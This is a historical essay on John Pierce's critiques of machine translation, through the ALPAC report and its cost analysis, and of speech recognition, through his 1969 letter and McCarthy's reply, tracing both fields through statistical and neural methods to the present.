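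S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N dollars.

The saving disappears between 17 and 18 readers, a figure Hutchins rounds to 20. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. With that many readers, the machine would have lost $126 per 1,000 words.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that machine translations take twice as long to read. ALPAC took this figure from Carroll's experiment, in which people timed themselves reading and rating isolated sentences. Orr and Small's readers were only 21 percent slower. At that rate, each extra reader would cost about 17 cents instead of 80, and the break-even point would rise to about 83 readers. Human translation would still cost less overall at the agency with 175 copies, provided that people read about half of them.

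Post-editing made machine translations more readable but removed the saving. ALPAC estimated that 11 million Russian words a year, enough for 50 analysts, would cost about $400,000 to machine-translate and post-edit, and $240,000 to have translated by JPRS. The post-editing alone would occupy 14 people who knew Russian, and the committee thought an agency might as well have them translate the texts themselves.

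### The draft of May 1965

Pierce had written down the main conclusions before some of this evidence existed. A draft report of the NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing, as he then called ALPAC, carries his name and the date May 4, 1965. He told the members in a covering letter that he had revised it to take account of a text by Hays and their last meeting, so it is not purely his own work. The draft already contains the verdict on machine translation, the surplus of translators and the two grounds for support, and it refers to data from Carroll's experiment. But Orr and Small's reading tests date from the end of June, and the draft's list of appendices includes none for the cost calculation.

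The committee changed several details before publication:

- In the draft, Pierce refused to agree with a commentator who had called the earliest researchers "charlatans and crooks". The committee cut the sentence, but kept his point that their work had produced valuable knowledge about language.
- Pierce put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $15 million over ten years. The published figure is $20 million.
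- He wrote that post-editing had taken longer than translation in the committee's own trial. The published version is that it took as long.
- He denied that translation services were too slow. The committee later found "considerable room for improvement" in their speed.

The third change slightly weakened the case against machines, but the revised wording was still harsh. Hutchins points out that eight of the translators in that trial found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. In the body of the report, the only person the committee quoted at length was a physicist who had hated it.

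### What Pierce wanted instead

ALPAC recommended spending on two things. One was practical help for human translators, including better ways to judge quality and computer-made glossaries. The committee was impressed by a West German military agency in Mannheim, where translators with ordinary reference books took on average 66 percent longer than those with a glossary made for the particular text. Those with the glossary also made a third fewer errors.

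The other was computational linguistics, which the committee wanted agencies to support as science, whether or not it helped translation. Computers had already changed how linguists thought about grammar. Researchers who programmed computers to find every possible structure of an ordinary sentence found far more ambiguity than linguists had expected.

Another Academy committee reviewed the report in March 1966 and feared that, read alone, it might lead agencies to stop funding computational linguistics as well. The committee's chairman, Harvey Brooks, asked Pierce to state what the field needed. Pierce wrote that small experiments and "miniature models of language" had been seriously deceptive, so the work had to be done on a large scale. He thought this would require $600,000 or $700,000 a year at one institution and would be justified at four or five. He considered a total of $2.5 to $3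 million a year reasonable, preferably from the NSF, not counting work aimed at immediate applications.

ALPAC put total spending on machine translation at $19.8 million over roughly a decade, or about $2 million a year. Pierce was therefore proposing to close an old project and spend more on a new one, much as he had argued on PSAC. Brooks forwarded the statement with the report but noted that his committee had not weighed it against the NSF's other programmes. According to Slocum (1985), ALPAC's recommendations took effect except the one on funding long-term research in computational linguistics.

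### What critics answered

R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had never discussed the subject with his team. He predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years, which was far too optimistic. Oak Ridge National Laboratory provided better evidence against the committee's conclusion. François Kertesz, who helped run its information service, reported that 16 to 20 scientists there regularly used unedited machine translations from Russian. These cost no less than human translations but arrived much sooner. ALPAC had considered only two attempts to give readers raw output, both unsatisfactory, and had not accounted for the value of a fast, rough translation.

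Hutchins made three main criticisms thirty years later. He first objected that the committee had compared its four samples with sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, and had remarked that the older ones were more readable. The comparison is plainly unfair as a measure of progress, because the 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences that its builders had chosen, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text and two of them were still experimental. But ALPAC described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and used them to show how misleading a demonstration could be.

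He also faulted ALPAC for considering only the needs of US scientists and agencies, which meant translating Russian documents. It ignored commerce and industry, where demand for translation between many languages was growing. The narrow focus is understandable, because the three agencies had asked for advice about their own programmes, but Hutchins thought it reinforced an "Anglo-centric insularity" in American research while work continued in Europe and Japan.

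Hutchins's last criticism is that ALPAC's $20 million total for spending on machine translation was too high. It includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $35,033 for conferences and $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England. It also includes almost $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider directly related to machine translation. Up to two thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million may have gone on computer equipment. Hutchins put the real figure at $12–13 million, closer to Pierce's draft than to the published report. ALPAC had acknowledged that other estimates were possible, depending on what one counted.

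Hutchins conceded that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money, and that the committee was right to call for translators' aids and more basic research.

### What happened to the funding

The report appeared in November 1966. Hutchins writes that it ended substantial US government funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced other scientists that the subject was hopeless. He adds that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

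Several projects had already ended, however. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan stopped theirs in 1962, and Oettinger's university, Harvard, followed in 1964. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, though by then its system was running at Oak Ridge and at a European atomic research centre in Italy. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $600,000 in 1963. It rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell to $680,000 in 1965, before the committee had shared its report with anyone outside.

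Two projects also continued after the report, one at Wayne State University until 1972 and the other at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

### How well do machines translate now?

Machines now often match or beat professional translators without any editing. The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 round of the annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which professional annotators judged translations of deliberately difficult texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system, beat the other models in 14.

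Machine translation systems have improved since then. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere describes an expanded version of the 2024 competition's test as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and calls the 2026 test significantly harder. Post-editing has also improved. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge ranked post-edited machine output above translations that people had written from scratch. This may be partly because the judge penalizes the freer choices that human translators make.

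None of this repeats ALPAC's test, which was of translation from scientific Russian into English. The 2025 competition used news, stories, speech, social media and similar material, and did not test translation into English. Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems still had trouble with specialist terms and non-standard writing. A closer match is a 2026 competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the German university FAU, reports that models still fell well behind human experts in using the experts' preferred terminology.

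Even so, ALPAC's statement that useful translation needs a human editor is no longer true. Its cost argument fails as well. If people can read a machine's version as fast as a human one, the last term of the equation is zero, and the machine saves money however many readers there are. Better machines do not change ALPAC's finding that there was a surplus of translators in the 1960s, but ALPAC measured the need for translation when agencies paid at least $9 per 1,000 words.

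## Why did Pierce attack speech recognition research, and what was the reply?

Pierce attacked speech recognition research because he thought easy money had drawn people to a problem they could not solve and were learning little from. He believed that listeners guess much of what they hear, so a machine that typed whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's command of the language. A reply drafted at Stanford in 1969 accepted much of this account of listening but not his conclusion. Engineers later built useful recognisers using statistics about which words follow which, without making the machines understand speech.

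### Learning about speech by writing a book

Pierce and Edward David took over the management of speech research at Bell Labs in the 1950s, when the field was new to both of them. David and colleagues recount that, on the way to a speech seminar in New York, Pierce asked David what he knew about speech and hearing. "Very little," said David, so Pierce proposed they write a book on the subject. They signed a contract after the seminar, and *Man's World of Sound* came out in 1958. David also recruited people who knew more, including James Flanagan, who had worked on voice coding at MIT and joined in 1957, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Sultan of Sound*.

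Bell Labs was working on speech recognition before Pierce took charge. In 1952 its engineers built Audrey, which identified the spoken digits zero to nine using a six-foot rack of electronics. Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* gives its accuracy as 90 percent, and only for its inventor's voice. Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* gives 97 to 99 percent for one speaker and says the machine needed adjusting for each new voice.

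In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider expected significant speech recognition by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. But Lindgren's 1960s survey, *Machine recognition of human language*, found that machines able to recognise natural speech still seemed "far away". Pierce was not alone in doubting that success was near.

### Glamour and money

"Whither Speech Recognition?" appeared as a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. Its abstract, reproduced by IEEE (2021), summarizes Pierce's complaint: "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

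Pierce blamed the lavish funding of science after the Second World War, and especially after Sputnik. He compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer or going to the moon. Apollo 11 had landed on the moon that July. One reader calls the comparison an outrage in the comments on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), and the linguist Mark Liberman replies that Pierce probably meant commercially viable moon trips. Pierce also listed space among the fields where people had behaved strangely since Sputnik, although NASA had launched his own Echo satellite during the same boom.

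Artificial intelligence was on that list too. David and colleagues recalled Pierce's "mostly real stupidity" remark after his death, but give no date for it. Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) quotes it without "mostly". In *The AI Balloon* (2025), Noll remembers Pierce contrasting artificial intelligence with the "natural stupidity" of humans. Pierce may have made the joke more than once.

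The Stanford reply survives as a file dated November 29, 1969, in the directory of John McCarthy, who ran the university's artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy probably wrote it, though the use of "we" may mean that a colleague helped. It has gaps where Pierce's job title and the name of his translation committee should go, and it is unclear whether McCarthy finished it or sent it to the journal. Pierce published a second letter, "Whither Speech Recognition II", in 1970.

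McCarthy wrote that he was replying more out of respect for Pierce's position in the research-funding establishment than for his arguments. He said there was nothing to answer in Pierce's charge that researchers used glamour to "sell suckers", because Pierce had given no evidence and made no exceptions.

### Guessing what people say

Pierce's scientific argument began with the claim that people generally cannot recognise spoken English sound by sound, or even word by word. He thought they have a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess the rest. He quoted the psychologist William James, who had written in 1899 that memory supplies much of what we think we hear.

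In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Furui (2015) retells Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train. A native English speaker can follow it when a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. Both listeners hear the same sounds, so the native speaker must be using a better knowledge of the language. Pierce concluded that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that would type whatever anyone said to it, was "simply impossible" without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. The example shows that such knowledge helps when the sound is poor, but it is weaker evidence that a machine needs it when someone speaks clearly into a good microphone.

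McCarthy agreed that speakers often leave sounds out and that typing their words correctly often requires understanding. But nobody yet knew how far a program could get with sounds and grammar alone. Even a rough phonetic transcript might be readable, or another program might be able to improve it. Other researchers were working on meaning, and their results could be added when ready.

His best answer was that when people talk to the computer itself, the program might be able to identify which messages make sense as well as any human could. Noll saw an example in the early 1970s at McCarthy's laboratory, where a robotic arm moved small blocks around a table in response to spoken commands. Only a few commands make sense for such an arm, so a program can rule out most English words before it processes any speech.

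Pierce saw little point in talking to computers. He compared it to steering a car with reins and the calls used for horses, and thought keyboards, punched cards and screens worked well. McCarthy replied that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

### Was 95 percent any use?

Pierce estimated that recognisers got about 95 percent of words right when the vocabulary was small and there were few speakers, but he could not see an economically sound use for such systems. McCarthy reported almost the same accuracy at Stanford, where a program recognised 100 words in real time on a PDP-10 computer. ARPA was paying for speech work there, including Vicens's 1969 doctoral thesis, *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*.

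An accuracy of 95 percent means one wrong word in twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-word command completely right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

so about four commands in ten would contain a mistake. McCarthy admitted that this was not good enough. He thought recognition might pay its way in limited jobs, such as controlling a shared computer, after a few more years of work and a tenfold improvement in machines. The computer could also show users what it thought it had heard, which would let them catch mistakes.

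Pierce distrusted accuracy statistics because accuracy fell sharply when conditions changed. Church thinks most of Pierce's critics failed to answer this objection. David Roe and Jay Wilpon replied to Pierce in 1993 that speech recognition had become a commercial reality. They also reported that recognisers were quite accurate in the laboratory but made far more errors in real conditions.

In the letter, Pierce was harshest about what researchers were learning. He wrote that most of them behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers". Furui summarizes him as saying that they were having experiences rather than doing experiments. Pierce also warned that skilful deception can succeed faster than science. His example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's "doctor" program, which could hold a conversation without understanding it.

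McCarthy replied that most of these researchers were seriously learning about speech and about how to write programs that worked in very complex circumstances, though he admitted he had not taken a survey. He conceded that their results were often obscure and that this was often the experimenters' fault. Computer science was too new to have settled what a good experiment was. Pierce thought speech recognition failed both of his usual tests for research, because it was neither good enough nor useful enough.

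### The halt at Bell Labs

McCarthy thought Pierce's letter was aimed at the people who funded researchers, not at the researchers themselves. He also wrote that Pierce had already ended speech recognition research at Bell Labs, and that Pierce's committee had done a "hatchet job" on machine translation.

Furui, who joined the laboratories of the Japanese telephone company NTT in 1970, confirms that the thinking in the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research for several years, until Fumitada Itakura came from NTT and restarted it. McCarthy wrote within weeks of the letter that the research had already stopped, so Pierce may have made the decision before he published. Furui doesn't date the restart, but a gap of several years would put it after Pierce left Bell Labs in 1971.

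In Speech Technology's *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*, Flanagan said that several people from Bell Labs gave papers at an acoustics congress in Tokyo and got to know Itakura and other Japanese researchers there and on later visits. This led to a research exchange between the two telephone companies. Church counts Bell Labs among those leading the statistical approach to language by the 1990s.

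### New money after the letter

Church says the letter had a chilling effect on funding. Roe and Wilpon, quoted in the blog post *Pierce’s harsh criticism*, thought it had succeeded in "curtailing, but not stopping" the research. Outside Bell Labs, though, two large American projects began within three years.

ARPA started a speech understanding program in 1971. According to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*, a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell first defined success. By 1976 a system had to handle about 1,000 words in an artificial grammar, spoken by cooperative people in a quiet room, and misinterpret less than 10 percent of what they said. The group also wanted researchers to test their systems on shared public data, because otherwise nobody could understand their claims. This partly answered Pierce's complaint about obscure results.

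One system, Harpy from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and got the meaning wrong 5 percent of the time, although it needed about 80 seconds to process each second of speech. It depended on the kind of restriction McCarthy had proposed, since its grammar allowed few words at each point.

The usual measure of this is perplexity. If the next word has an average uncertainty of *H* bits, the perplexity is 2^*H*, roughly the number of equally likely words the machine must choose between. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, puts the perplexity of ARPA's task at only 2. His own group at IBM began with an artificial grammar whose perplexity was about 7.

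According to Jelinek, IBM worried that its customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot more. The company set up a speech recognition group in early 1972, and Jelinek, an information theorist, took charge that summer.

### How IBM's statistical method worked

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given the sound *A*, the program looked for the string of words *W* that made this product as large as possible:

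P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability of that sound if the speaker said those words. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words. If one word fits the sound twice as well as another, but the other is 50 times as likely in that place, the program will choose the second word by 25 to 1.

The group used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model. These treat a word as a chain of states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. The program receives only the sounds and calculates how likely each chain was to have produced them.

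The language model was harder to build. The group assumed it should involve English grammar, and one of its linguists promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group settled for trigrams, estimating the probability of each word from the two words before it. If a collection of text contains "in the" 1,000 times and "in the port" 20 times, the estimated probability of "port" after "in the" is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 percent.

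A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000³, or 125 billion, trigrams, and most of them will never turn up in the text. The program would treat all of these as impossible and make a mistake whenever someone said one. So the group mixed in frequencies for pairs of words and for single words:

P = λ₃ × f(three words) + λ₂ × f(two words) + λ₁ × f(one word).

Here *f* is the word's frequency after the previous two words, after the previous one, or anywhere. The weights λ add up to 1, and the group chose them to give the best predictions.

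By 1984 the group's Tangora system could transcribe sentences in essentially real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The sentences came from IBM's correspondence instead of an artificial grammar. The system was still far from a general phonetic typewriter. Readers had to pause between words, and it needed separate training for each voice.

Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not improve the predictions, but for years the group remained "sure" that a proper grammatical model would do better. According to Language Log, Jelinek's favourite adjective for models like the trigram was "moronic". In the comments there, Bill Benzon, a former student of the ALPAC member David Hays, recalls summarising the ARPA project's technical reports for a journal in the 1970s. Speech recognition seemed daunting to him then, as it had to Pierce. He thought such methods should not have produced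 such good results.

### From statistics to neural networks

Furui divides the technology into four generations:

- In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers used analogue filters, logic circuits and rules of thumb to pick out the resonant frequencies of speech. This was the work that Pierce attacked.
- In the 1970s, they stretched or compressed each recording in time to match stored examples.
- In the 1980s, they adopted hidden Markov models and statistical language models, which they then refined for two decades.
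- From about 2010, deep neural networks brought a large improvement in accuracy.

Even so, machines remained well behind people for a long time. Lippmann (1997) compared them on six collections of speech, from small vocabularies to telephone conversations, and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors. Around 1990, an audience at NTT asked Furui how long machines would take to match humans, and he asked them to wait another 20 years. In 2015 he wrote that useful systems were widely used but still not as good as people.

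In 2015 Noll, an old colleague of Pierce's, gave up his own doubts. He wrote in *Speech Recognition Reassessed* that a Garmin navigation unit had impressed him after decades of thinking poorly of the technology. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) reports that deep learning had cut error rates dramatically, but that recognisers still worked only "for some people, most of the time". Recognisers now use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and Noll now lists speech recognition among the standard parts of a chatbot. People use it every day for dictation, captions and voice commands, so Pierce's doubt that it would have an economic use has not held up.

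### Did the machines need to understand?

Pierce wrote that the performance of speech recognizers would stay very limited unless they understood speech almost as well as a native speaker. The trigram model is good evidence against him. It predicts each word from only the two before it, without using their meaning, yet it helped turn speech recognition into a commercial product.

But the trigram also supports his account of listening, because it supplies the kind of expectations about what someone will say that Pierce thought listeners got from memory. An experiment in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* shows how much recognition depends on these expectations. Recognisers there used language models that left different amounts of uncertainty about the next word. They made more errors as the uncertainty rose, and the logarithm of the ratio of wrong words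 to right ones increased roughly in a straight line. Recognition of unpredictable words was poor even when people spoke carefully in good conditions.

Some of the remaining errors were also the kind Pierce would have expected. Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda* examines Google's automatic transcript of a 2018 lecture on unsolved problems in speech recognition. The transcript was impressively good overall, but many of its mistakes came from a lack of common sense about the context rather than from noise or accent.

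For this reason, Furui thought Pierce's letter deserved another reading. Recognisers in 2015 took their knowledge of language from written text, although people do not talk the way they write. Listeners also use intonation, the topic and what they know about how voices change with emotion or in an echoing room. Furui wanted researchers to study this knowledge seriously and build it into their systems, now that neural networks could handle large amounts of data and complex information.

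Pierce was right that a recogniser needs to know a lot about language, but he greatly overestimated how much it needs to be useful. The navigation unit that changed Noll's mind in 2015 is a better test of Pierce's claim than today's systems, because it was useful without anything like a native speaker's understanding of English. The largest neural networks now encode far more knowledge of language than a trigram model did.
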